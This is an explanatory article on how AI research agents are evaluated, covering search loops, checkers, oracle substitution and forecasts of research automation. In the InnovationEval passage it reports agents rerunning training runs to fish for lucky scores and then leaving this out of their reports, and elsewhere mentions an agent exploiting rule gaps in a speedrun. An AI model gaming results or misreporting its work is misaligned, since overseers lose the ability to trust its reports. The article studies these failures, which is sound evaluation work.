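Google's AlphaEvolve does this on a much larger scale. It maintains a population of programs, has language models write variations on them, and scores each new program automatically. The prompts include earlier programs chosen for both their scores and their variety. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

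### What limits a search

A search agent needs both a policy for choosing which version to work on next and editing steps that turn that version into a new one. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested which of the two limits AIDE. They used 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. An attempt succeeds if its result would have won a medal against the human competitors.

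AIDE uses a greedy policy, always working on the version with the best score. Toledo and colleagues kept its editing steps and replaced the policy with more exploratory ones, including a tree search and an evolutionary method. This made almost no difference. They then improved the editing steps, for example by showing the model only the most relevant earlier attempts and asking for simple solutions first. This raised the greedy policy's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. The best combination of policy and editing steps reached 47.7%, but the additional gain of about two points could easily be due to chance.

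The checker, which scored programs on validation data, mattered more than either. Each agent could use these scores during the search and chose its final program by them, but medals depended on separate test data. If the agents had submitted the program with the best test score, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. In the runs that make up this difference, the agent had written a program good enough for a medal but submitted a different one. This estimate is somewhat too high because the best test score partly reflects luck, but submitting the three best candidates by validation score still added about ten points.

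The same group built a new agent to address these problems. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, took the scoring away from the agent. Their system sets aside the same data for every program, hides the answers, and uses one part of the data to guide the search and another to choose the final program. They measured the agent's percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors it beat, on 30 competitions:

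| Version of the agent | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Simpler editing steps | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Separate attempts that don't build on one another | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents score their own programs | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Without the reliable checker, two more days of search produced no improvement. The better editing steps helped most in the first few hours, and their advantage shrank to about two points by the end. They save time, but a simpler agent can largely catch up by making more attempts.

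Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap between validation and test scores to overfitting, in which a search gradually adapts to the peculiarities of the validation data. The later results suggest that noise causes the gap instead. When agents score their own programs, a program can look good because of an easy data split or a bug in the evaluation, and the search then builds on it. When every program was scored on the same hidden data, choosing the winner by its score on the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on fresh data.

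The results for separate attempts also show that the simple formula fails when attempts build on each other, because it treats each one as a new start. A search that builds on its successes can reach programs that the model would rarely write in one attempt. Eight chips running separate attempts did about as well as a single chip whose agent built on its earlier work.

More elaborate policies don't reliably help, however. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 research tasks, using the same model, code editor and number of experiments for each strategy. Scores are the average improvement as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible results. The simplest strategy, *Autoresearch*, scored 0.192, and the tree search from the second version of The AI Scientist scored 0.193. *Autoresearch* did best on tasks where small changes often helped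 and poorly where they rarely did, probably because it discards any change that doesn't help immediately. A strategy that began greedily and branched out when progress stopped scored 0.208. That lead is small, and Zou and colleagues grouped the tasks only after the runs, but the explanation is plausible.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, removed the policy altogether. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, they had a model write many separate programs and kept the best. With a budget of $20 per problem, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of the nine. Adding some earlier programs to the prompt, without selecting the best ones, raised the count to six. The exact counts are uncertain because they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem.

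### Why the gains are often shallow

The changes that agents find tend to be small adjustments. In *autoresearch*, they included new settings for the optimizer, which updates the model during training, and even a different random seed. Cunningham and Shetty compare such changes with human ones in a public competition to train a GPT-2 model the fastest. People invented Muon, an optimizer that cut the training time by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. One contribution from an AI system replaced slow loops with library calls, and another combined two operations on the chip, for gains of about 1% each. These came after the competition had been running for some time, though, and late improvements are usually smaller whoever makes them.

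Cunningham and Shetty explain this with a model of apple picking. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only the share λ that hangs low enough. If people and agents spend x_H and x_A on searching and find apples at rates r_H and r_A, the share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term represents the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. The chance that an agent has found a given low apple is 1 − e^(−r_A x_A), the formula for repeated attempts when effort is continuous rather than divided into separate tries. The chance that an agent has found a given high apple is always zero.

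Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and, for the same money, search five times as fast as people. With rates of 2 and 0.4, the shares left on the tree are:

| Money spent | Agents alone (%) | People alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 48 | 67 |
| 2 units | 41 | 45 |
| 3 units | 40 | 30 |
| 5 units | 40 | 14 |

The agents start much faster, but the second unit of money spent on them adds only seven percentage points, and people overtake them during the third. An agent doing a week's worth of human work in one run therefore doesn't mean that four runs would do a month's worth. In the model, the best plan is to spend on agents until they run out of easy improvements, and then on people.

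An older experiment shows the same pattern. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and 61 human experts seven research engineering tasks. Most of the agents' solutions were hardly better than the starting program, but the agents produced solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and a few were excellent. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents used models from 2024 and may have fallen behind partly because they were bad at long tasks, rather than because they had run out of reachable improvements.

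The apple-picking model defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so it doesn't predict how high any particular agent can reach. Cunningham and Shetty give only loose estimates for March 2026, valuing an agent's search at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. Better AI models should reach higher. The simple version of the model also assumes that people and agents search at random, whereas a real agent might learn from one discovery where to look for the next.

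### How repetition changes the three models

The agent from the first comparison of the three models scored 0.95 for coding, 0.90 for execution and only 0.30 for experiment design, so an attempt that needs all three succeeds 26% of the time. Suppose the agent repeats these steps and checks each result with its analysis skill, which scored 0.85, accepting 85% of good results and 15% of bad ones. The table shows how often it ends up with a good result, both with its actual design score and with a score of only 0.10.

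| Design score | Checker | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 30 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Perfect | 26 | 95 | Almost 100 |
| 0.10 | Perfect | 9 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.30 | 85% of good, 15% of bad | 22 | 65 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 85% of good, 15% of bad | 7 | 31 | 35 |

The multiplicative model still applies within each attempt, but making more attempts can compensate for a low score if the checker is good. When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts helps about as much as doubling the experiment design score, so experiment design may no longer be the bottleneck even if it is still the agent's worst skill.

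The weakest-link model fits the checker better, because the checker's errors set a limit that more attempts can't raise. A weak checker also limits how far more attempts can make up for weak ideas. With the imperfect checker, the agent with a design score of 0.10 never gets above 35%, because its bad attempts so outnumber its good ones that most of the results the checker accepts are bad. Steps outside the loop, such as choosing the question and writing the paper, still get only one attempt, and their scores multiply the final result as before.

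The additive model becomes more accurate when a search collects many small improvements that each contribute something, like the 20 changes in *autoresearch*.

### What more attempts can't repair

A search can only find solutions that are allowed by the way the problem is formulated. Gideoni and colleagues studied one problem where the goal was to find the smallest possible upper bound for a mathematical quantity. Every search method, simple or complex, lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then reformulated the problem to include a larger class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482, a total improvement about twenty times as large. An agent could perhaps search over formulations too, since the bound would still measure success. But the bound wouldn't show whether the problem was worth solving, however far the agent lowered it.

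The more changes an agent tries, the more likely a noisy metric is to mislead it. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and random variation between runs gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best of the 100 will typically seem to improve accuracy by about 0.25 points. An agent can get the same kind of false gain by rerunning one experiment until the noise looks like an improvement. The gain from the new random seed in *autoresearch* was probably noise of this kind, because changing the seed doesn't improve the method. Gideoni and colleagues saw the effect when they used search to design scaffolds for solving competition mathematics. With only three evaluations of each candidate, all the search methods picked scaffolds that did worse on new problems than a majority vote among the model's answers. Repeating the evaluation for the most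 promising candidates helps, but it leaves less of the budget for new ideas.

Some attempts also take too long to repeat many times. At one useful change in 35, *autoresearch* needs about three hours per improvement when each run takes five minutes. If each run took a week, it would need eight months. This is one reason Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do less well at pre-training, the long and costly first stage of training a large model, than at improving prompts or scaffolds. A laboratory can test ideas on small models first, but these tests are less reliable because some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

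## Finding the bottleneck by replacing one component with a correct answer

An agent's lowest component score is the obvious place to look for its bottleneck, but it can be the wrong place. Repeated attempts can make up for a low score, one cause can produce failures in several components, and a separate test may be easier or harder than the same work within a project. Oracle substitution measures the effect of a component on the whole project instead. An oracle here is a source of correct answers, such as an expert or a published solution. The procedure has four steps:

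1. Run the agent unaided on a set of projects and count the successes.
2. Choose one component and prepare a correct output for it in each project.
3. Run the agent on the same projects again, giving it that output and leaving the rest of the work to it.
4. Compare the two success rates, then do the same for the other components.

In the student's data-selection project, an experienced researcher could write the experiment design and the agent could do everything else. If the agent finished many more projects of this kind with the researcher's designs than with its own, then getting better at design would help it finish many more projects.

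### A chain of three stages

Suppose an agent designs experiments correctly 80% of the time, writes correct code 50% of the time and analyses results correctly 40% of the time. If it gets one attempt at each stage and failures are independent, it completes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, of its projects. Supplying a correct output for a stage raises that stage's success rate to 100%.

| Supplied | Projects completed | Gain | Sum of the single gains |
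|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | – | – |
| Design | 0.20 | 0.04 | – |
| Code | 0.32 | 0.16 | – |
| Analysis | 0.40 | 0.24 | – |
| Design and code | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Design and analysis | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Code and analysis | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Analysis is the bottleneck, since supplying a correct analysis helps most. But the gains from supplying one stage at a time add up to 44 percentage points, while supplying all three together gains 84. Correct code adds 16 points when the agent does its own analysis and 40 when the analysis is already correct. An evaluator therefore can't treat the gain from correcting one component as that component's share of the agent's failures.

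Ratios work better in this case. Supplying code doubles the completion rate, supplying analysis multiplies it by 2.5, and supplying both multiplies it by five. If supplying two components together gives a ratio different from the product of their separate ratios, the multiplicative model is wrong for those components.

Suppose another agent gets both coding and analysis right in half of its projects and both wrong in the other half, which are harder, so it completes 50%. Supplying correct code alone doesn't raise the completion rate, because the analysis still fails in the hard projects. Supplying correct analysis alone doesn't raise it either, because the code still fails. Supplying both raises it to 100%. An evaluator who tested only single substitutions would have concluded that neither component mattered.

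Adding up the gains from single substitutions can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose leaked test texts ruin 20% of an agent's projects. Supplying a clean split of the data prevents the leaks, and supplying a checker that always finds them lets the agent repair them. Each substitution alone gains 20 points, but making both also gains only 20.

Supplying correct answers for every component at once is a useful test of the experiment itself. If the agent still fails, the cause must be a mistake in a supplied answer, a problem in passing work from one stage to the next, or an error in the final checker.

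Smaller effects take more projects to detect. With separate sets of projects, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level requires a little over 50 projects per condition for analysis, about 110 for code and more than 1,400 for design. Using the same projects in both conditions usually lowers these numbers because it removes some of the variation in difficulty.

The supplied output must also fit the agent's earlier work. If the evaluator supplies the program from a published paper, the agent also receives the paper's experiment design. The completion rate in the example then rises to 0.40 instead of 0.32, which makes coding look more important than it is. To replace only the code, someone has to write a correct program for the agent's own design, even when that design is bad. Similarly, someone who correctly analyzes the agent's results may have to conclude that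 the experiment was worthless. With published solutions, it is much easier to supply every stage up to a certain point than to replace a single stage in the middle.

### Giving agents a method they had failed to discover

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that provides the most recent evidence about leading models. The agent has to invent a post-training technique that beats a strong baseline. Post-training is the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Epoch compares the improvement with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method devised by people in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

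GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each of them 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had them carry out the whole project, from the first idea to the final analysis. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and they showed signs of memorizing its details. In a further experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

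| Model | Access to the human method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Memorized | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Memorized | Tried SDPO, gave it up, and stayed below its score |
| Claude Fable 5 | The paper's text | Below SDPO's score |

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement. Sol seems to have achieved even that part by copying older methods it had access to.

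The agents' reports gave a very different impression. When they stopped making progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually make a useless method look better. The logs show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

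If Epoch had accepted these reports, the unaided agents would have appeared to succeed, and supplying the human method would have appeared to help little. Oracle substitution therefore requires the evaluator to measure the result of every run in the same way and not rely on the agent's account.

Owen and Bye conclude from the runs with knowledge of SDPO that carrying out ideas, and not only having them, remains a bottleneck. The results support that conclusion on this task, because Fable 5 had a complete description of a successful method and still couldn't match it. But they don't show that execution is a larger obstacle than ideas. Suppose, hypothetically, that Fable 5 had reached 80% of SDPO's gain with the paper and none of it without the paper. Imperfect execution would then have lost it 20% of the gain, far less than the 80% lost by not having the idea.

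The results from the two models with memorized knowledge are harder to interpret. Both models were newer than the unaided ones, so greater general ability may partly explain any better results. A model's memory of a paper may also be incomplete. Epoch had asked for a novel technique, which could have discouraged an agent from reproducing one it knew. Astra based its method on a partial version of SDPO without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after several negative experiments. Fable 5.1's decision might reflect poor coding, poor tuning or a mistaken judgment about when to stop, and "execution" covers all three.

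The only clean comparison comes from Fable 5, which attempted the task both with and without the paper. But both attempts concern a single method, which was chosen because it had worked. Other researchers with the same paper and 3,000 hours of computing might also fall short of its published result, and without their scores it is unclear how much of the shortfall is peculiar to AI. A second useful substitution would be to have skilled engineers implement the agents' own ideas as well as possible. If those ideas still produced little improvement, better execution alone would not have been enough.

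The older GPT-5 agent on *ResearchGym* also fell short, even after Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the main idea of a missing method, so the finding isn't unique to SDPO.

### Hints at different levels of detail

A substitution can be partial. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) varied how much information agents had about an improvement they had to reproduce. Its 19 tasks come from a public competition to train a GPT-2 model as fast as possible, which had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three. In each task, the agent starts from the training program behind one record and tries to match the next record.

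The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers. If the old record was ten minutes, the new one is eight and the agent reaches 9.2, it has recovered 40%. The agent may receive no hint, or one or more of these:

- pseudocode, which sets out the change step by step in a form close to a program
- a description of the change in ordinary language
- a short text in the style of a research paper

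Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average. The table shows the results with hints for two of the four models. Each range covers five ways of organizing the search.

| Hint | o3-mini (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 |
| Description | 16–26 | 6–10 |
| Short paper | 12–25 | 9–20 |
| Pseudocode and description | 27–38 | 20–28 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 |

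A verbal description of the change helped o3-mini much less than pseudocode did. Pseudocode provides part of the implementation as well as the idea, so it also replaces some of the agent's coding. The gap suggests that o3-mini's difficulty was largely in turning a known idea into a working program. Even with pseudocode, it recovered less than half of the speedup.

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes in the hints and produced faulty code, whereas without a hint it often left the program unchanged. Extra information could also hurt o3-mini. In the simplest search method, which writes many separate programs and keeps the best, adding the other two hints to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score from 40% to 24%. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too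 new for the models to know. Giving them an explanation of the module with examples lowered o3-mini's score on that task from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

These negative effects show that the result of a substitution depends on whether the agent can use what it receives. A small gain might mean that the agent already had good ideas, or that it lacked them and couldn't use better ones. One way to tell is to check whether the supplied change appears in the agent's program. If the change is there but the program still isn't faster, the agent probably implemented it poorly. If the change is missing, the run provides little evidence about the idea's value.

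The models in this test are old, and newer ones can do more without hints. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a similar competition in which the trained model recognizes small images. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no new ideas for improving the best known program, so they worked from an earlier record and mostly shortened its training schedule. Fable introduced new changes to the best program, but as the post's title indicates, it also exploited gaps in the rules, so its raw score would exaggerate how good its ideas were.

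### Removing more and more of the code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varies the help in the opposite direction. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, starts with a published paper's complete code and removes the contents of one or more functions (named blocks of code). The agent receives the paper without its numerical results, the rest of the code, and the commands that run the experiments. It must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the correct ones. The benchmark draws on four papers and 85 functions, averaging about 26 lines each.

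If the chances of writing two functions correctly were independent, the success rate with two missing would be roughly the square of the rate with one missing. The observed rates were lower for all four models:

| Model | One function missing (%) | Two missing (%) | Square of the first rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
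| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

With five functions missing, most models almost never succeeded. One reason for the steep decline is that models can often infer from the remaining code what a missing function should do, so each function that Kim and colleagues removed added work and also took away a clue to the others. With one function missing, GPT-4o succeeded 35.3% of the time when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it couldn't. With four missing, it never succeeded without the paper.

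The decline is partly due to the agent having to reproduce more results when more functions were missing, about 6.1 on average with one missing and 8.7 with two. The mix of papers also changed, because a paper with many functions allows far more combinations. One of the four papers supplies 39% of the single functions but 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible groups of five. If its code is harder than the others', the success rate would fall for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues tested only 94 pairs, so the gaps between the last two columns could be partly chance.

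AutoExperiment shows how far an agent can get as more code is removed, but because only code is removed, it can't show whether coding limits the agent more than design or analysis. It does include two tests that substitute for other skills. In the first, Kim and colleagues picked out the relevant passages of the paper by hand, so the agent didn't have to find them. The agent did little better than it did with the whole paper. Finding the passages apparently wasn't the main problem, but agents also tended to imitate the surrounding code and pay less attention to the text, so they may not have used the passages properly.

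The second substitution replaced the checker. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when the agent made five attempts at each task and a perfect checker chose among them. When the model judged its own attempts, it achieved only part of this gain. Better checking could add the rest, much as it could recover the medals that Toledo and colleagues' agents lost by submitting the wrong program. But more than half of the tasks had no successful attempt to choose, so checking was not the bottleneck for those tasks.

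### Starting from correct earlier work

Many benchmarks give the agent correct work for every step before the one being tested. This measures how well the agent does that step when its inputs are sound. It differs from leaving a step out of the grading. For example, PaperBench Code-Dev, a test of reimplementing published papers, grades the code without running the experiments.

SUPER (Bogin et al., 2024) tests whether agents can set up and run the code of published research. It has 45 whole problems and 152 sub-problems taken from them. Each sub-problem starts with the earlier steps already done correctly, so an agent might only have to configure a training run in a working installation. GPT-4o solved 46.1% of the sub-problems but only 16.3% of the whole problems. Bragg and colleagues later reported that GPT-5 with the ReAct scaffold scored 41% on the whole problems.

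A sub-problem spares the agent both the earlier and the later steps of the whole problem, so the 30-point gap for GPT-4o isn't the gain from replacing one component. To measure the value of a correct installation, an evaluator would have to supply one and let the agent finish the rest of the problem.

SciCode, which Tian and colleagues introduced in the same year, consists of programming problems from scientific research. Each problem is a series of functions that build on one another, with a correct solution for each. The evaluator can let the model continue from its own earlier functions or from the correct ones. In the standard setting, the model continues from its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the sub-problems in the test set and 4.6% of the whole problems (three of 65). Adding notes on the scientific background, which substitute for the model's own knowledge, raised these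 scores to 35.4% and 12.3% (eight of 65).

If failures on SciCode's sub-problems had been independent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have solved only about 0.3% of the whole problems without the notes, since each has more than four parts on average. The sub-problems it solved were evidently concentrated in the easier problems. Giving it correct solutions to the first few parts of a hard problem might therefore help less than the sub-problem score suggests, because the remaining parts are probably hard too.

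Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the speedrunning competition. They had o3-mini reproduce several records in a row with all three hints, each time starting from its own previous program. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup. On the second, it recovered about 20%, compared with about 60% when it started from the correct program with the same hints. By the third, it recovered nothing.

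This is consistent with the idea that flaws in earlier work make later work harder, but part of it has a simpler explanation. An agent that has recovered only 60% of the first speedup starts the second task with a slower program. If the score still measures progress from the human record, as it does in the main experiment, the agent has to make up the lost time before it can score above zero. An evaluator could separate the two effects by giving the agent a correct program that is as slow as its own.

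### Answers that help too much

Supplying a correct answer for one component often makes later components easier too. An expert's program may have clear names, tests and tidy logs, which make the results easier to analyse. An expert's experiment design may also be simpler to code than the one the agent would have chosen. Attributing the whole gain to the replaced component then overstates its value. In the three-stage example, suppose a supplied design is also easier to code, raising the coding success rate from 0.5 to 0.7. The completion rate rises from 0.16 to 0.28 instead of 0.20, and design appears three times as valuable as it is.

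Evaluators can limit this effect by matching the supplied output to the agent's own in everything but correctness. For the data-selection project, they could replace the expert's designs with successful ones from the agent's other runs, which have its usual style and complexity. The method fails when the agent has never produced a good design, and it may favor easy projects, where good designs are common.

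For an open research question, there may be no correct output to supply, because more than one design can be sound and nobody may know which idea will work until someone tries it. An evaluator can still replace the agent's choice with one from a person or a stronger model, but this measures the value of that particular substitute. If the substitute is imperfect, the evaluator can identify the wrong bottleneck. Suppose experts succeed at 95% of the coding and 70% of the analysis in the three-stage chain. The agent completes 30% of the projects with expert code and 28% with expert analysis. Coding then looks like the bottleneck, although perfect analysis would help more than perfect code.

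Unpublished papers offer a partial way around the problem, because their authors know how the research turned out and the agent doesn't. In the shadow evaluations of Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, the original authors could have given a second set of agents the datasets they had chosen and their final hypothesis. If those agents had written acceptable papers, the first set's main problem would have been judgment about what to study. But a paper that its authors thought worth submitting comes from a question that produced useful results. Giving agents its hypothesis therefore also reveals that the project can succeed, which the authors didn't know when they chose it.

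## Forecasting research automation from component gains

Component scores have risen with almost every new generation of AI models. The three combining models give very different forecasts of the year in which AI will do research alone, even when they extend the same trend.

Suppose a project has 20 necessary steps, and an agent gets one attempt at each. It starts with a 60% chance of success on every step, its error rate halves each year, and its failures are independent. The last column of the table shows what happens if one step, perhaps choosing the hypothesis, stays at a 30% chance of success while the other 19 improve.

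| Year | Success on each improving step (%) | Projects completed if all 20 steps improve (%) | Projects completed if one step stays at 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 90 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 95 | 36 | 11 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 60 | 19 |
| 5 | 98.75 | 78 | 24 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 88 | 27 |

If all the steps improve together, the additive and weakest-link models both give the second column, a fast start that gradually levels off. The multiplicative model gives the third column, where the completion rate rises by one point in the first year while the step score rises by 20. Between years 2 and 4, the step score rises by 7.5 points and the completion rate by 48 points. Raising the success rate on every step from 90% to 99% increases the share of projects the agent completes from 12% to 82%. Someone who tracked only the component scores might conclude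 that progress was ending just as the agent became useful.

The lagging step widens the gap between the models' forecasts. In year 6, the weakest-link model gives 30% and the additive model 96%. If a new AI model then brought that step up to the level of the others, the average would increase by less than four points, while the completion rate would rise from 27% to 88%.

### Sudden success from steady progress

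Around 2022, several groups reported "emergent abilities" in language models, where small models scored almost nothing on a task and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced most of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer counts only when every piece of it is right, the score follows the multiplicative model, so it stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. When they scored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved gradually. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsh enough measure.

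Partial scores are useful to forecasters because they show progress long before the agent completes a project. But a laboratory that needs finished projects still sees a sudden jump in output, even if the model improved gradually.

It is hard to predict when the jump will come. An agent with 97% success per step completes 74% of ten-step projects, 54% of 20-step projects and 22% of 50-step projects, so miscounting the necessary steps can make a forecast wrong by years. Small errors in the step score matter just as much. Distinguishing a 98% success rate per step from a 99% rate takes about 2,300 attempts at each rate. Over 20 steps, those rates produce project success rates of 67% and 82%, which can be distinguished with only about 130 projects at each rate. Those projects contain about as many steps as the separate tests, so testing whole projects may take no more work, and it doesn't require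 assuming that steps succeed or fail independently.

Real completion rates will probably rise more gradually than in the table, because short and easy projects become feasible first and overlapping failures raise the completion rate before the steps are reliable. Error repair can also make the rise happen years earlier. If the agent in year 2 noticed and retried 80% of its mistakes, it would complete 64% of its projects, more than the table gives for year 4.

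### When only part of the work gets faster

Success rates can't determine how quickly research will speed up. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same reasoning applies to a research project. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

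1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. Making 60% of the work ten times faster speeds up the project 2.2 times. Making it a hundred times faster gives 2.5 times, and no improvement to that 60% can ever give more.

| Share of the work that speeds up (%) | Overall speedup if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speedup if it is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
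| 99 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

If agents work 100 times as fast as people, most of the speedup comes from automating the last 10% of the work. Automating the first 90% makes research about 9 times as fast, and automating the final 1% raises that from about 50 times to 100.

Amdahl's law also predicts that people will spend a larger share of their time on the work that hasn't been sped up. After the first 60% becomes ten times faster, the other 40% takes up 87% of the remaining time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, similarly predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. For example, an agent can write a training program in a minute but still has to wait a week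 for the training run to finish.

Unreliable agents save less time than their speed suggests. Suppose an agent attempts 60% of a project's tasks, working ten times as fast as a person, but succeeds at only 46% of them. A person redoes the failed tasks from the start and does the remaining 40% of the project. The project then takes 78% of its original time, a speedup of only 1.3. Raising the success rate to 90% would increase the speedup to 1.9, whereas making the agent infinitely fast at the same success rate would increase it to only 1.4. These figures assume that the person recognizes failures at once, so any time spent checking would reduce the speedup further.

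### People concentrating on the tasks that remain

Amdahl's law assumes that people do their remaining tasks as before and finish earlier. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb assume instead that people use the saved time to do those tasks better. In their model, as in Kremer's, the value of the result is the product of the qualities of all the tasks.

A small example shows how this works. A researcher has five hours for five tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. With an hour each, every quality is 1 and so is the product. If a machine takes over one task, the researcher has an hour and a quarter for each of the other four. Their product rises to 1.25⁴, or 2.44, and the value of the whole is 2.44 times the machine's quality. If the machine takes over k tasks with quality θ, the value is

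Y = θᵏ × (5 / (5 − k))^(5 − k)

and if it takes over all five, the value is θ⁵.

| Tasks automated | Machine half as good as an hour's work | Equally good | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 32 |

A machine half as good as the researcher is worth using for one task, because it lets the researcher give more attention to the others and do them better. A machine twice as good should do four of the five tasks, because the researcher can then spend all five hours on the remaining one. Automating all five tasks is best only when the machine is more than five times as good as the researcher was before any automation.

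A laboratory may also go from automating no tasks to automating several at once. If the machine is as good as the person and costs 1.9 per task, automating one task leaves 2.4 − 1.9, or about 0.5, and automating two leaves about 0.8. No number of automated tasks leaves as much as the original 1, so the laboratory would automate nothing. If the price falls to 1.7, automating one task still leaves only about 0.7, but automating two leaves about 1.2, so the laboratory would automate two at once.

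Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to automation, which add up the exposure of its separate tasks, overstate how many people machines will replace. Partial automation may even raise people's pay, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Under their model, demand for researchers may stay strong even when agents' average component score is high, until agents can do the remaining tasks too.

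However, the example exaggerates the benefit of concentrating. Someone who spends five times as long choosing a research question is unlikely to choose one five times as good. If quality means the chance of success, a person who already gets the design right 90% of the time has little room to improve.

### How far one kind of work can replace another

Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research has three main factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how easily strength in one task makes up for weakness in another. The exponent r in the power mean can represent the third. Suppose again that AI does 60% of the work and the other 40% stays as it was.

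| Exponent r | Research output if AI is 10 times as productive | Research output if AI is 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 6.4 | 60 |
| Close to 0 (geometric mean) | 4.0 | 16 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Minus infinity (weakest link) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The row for r = −1 is identical to Amdahl's law, because total time is the sum of the stage times, which makes overall speed the harmonic mean of the stage speeds. This row describes a laboratory where the people AI frees from coding move to the remaining work. If they can't move, perhaps because they don't know how to design experiments, and the stages follow a fixed sequence, the last row applies and faster coding adds nothing.

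Forecasts depend heavily on r. If tasks are additive, a hundredfold improvement in AI would transform research even if people still did 40% of it. If r is −1 or below, nearly all the benefit of improving the same components comes from the early gains.

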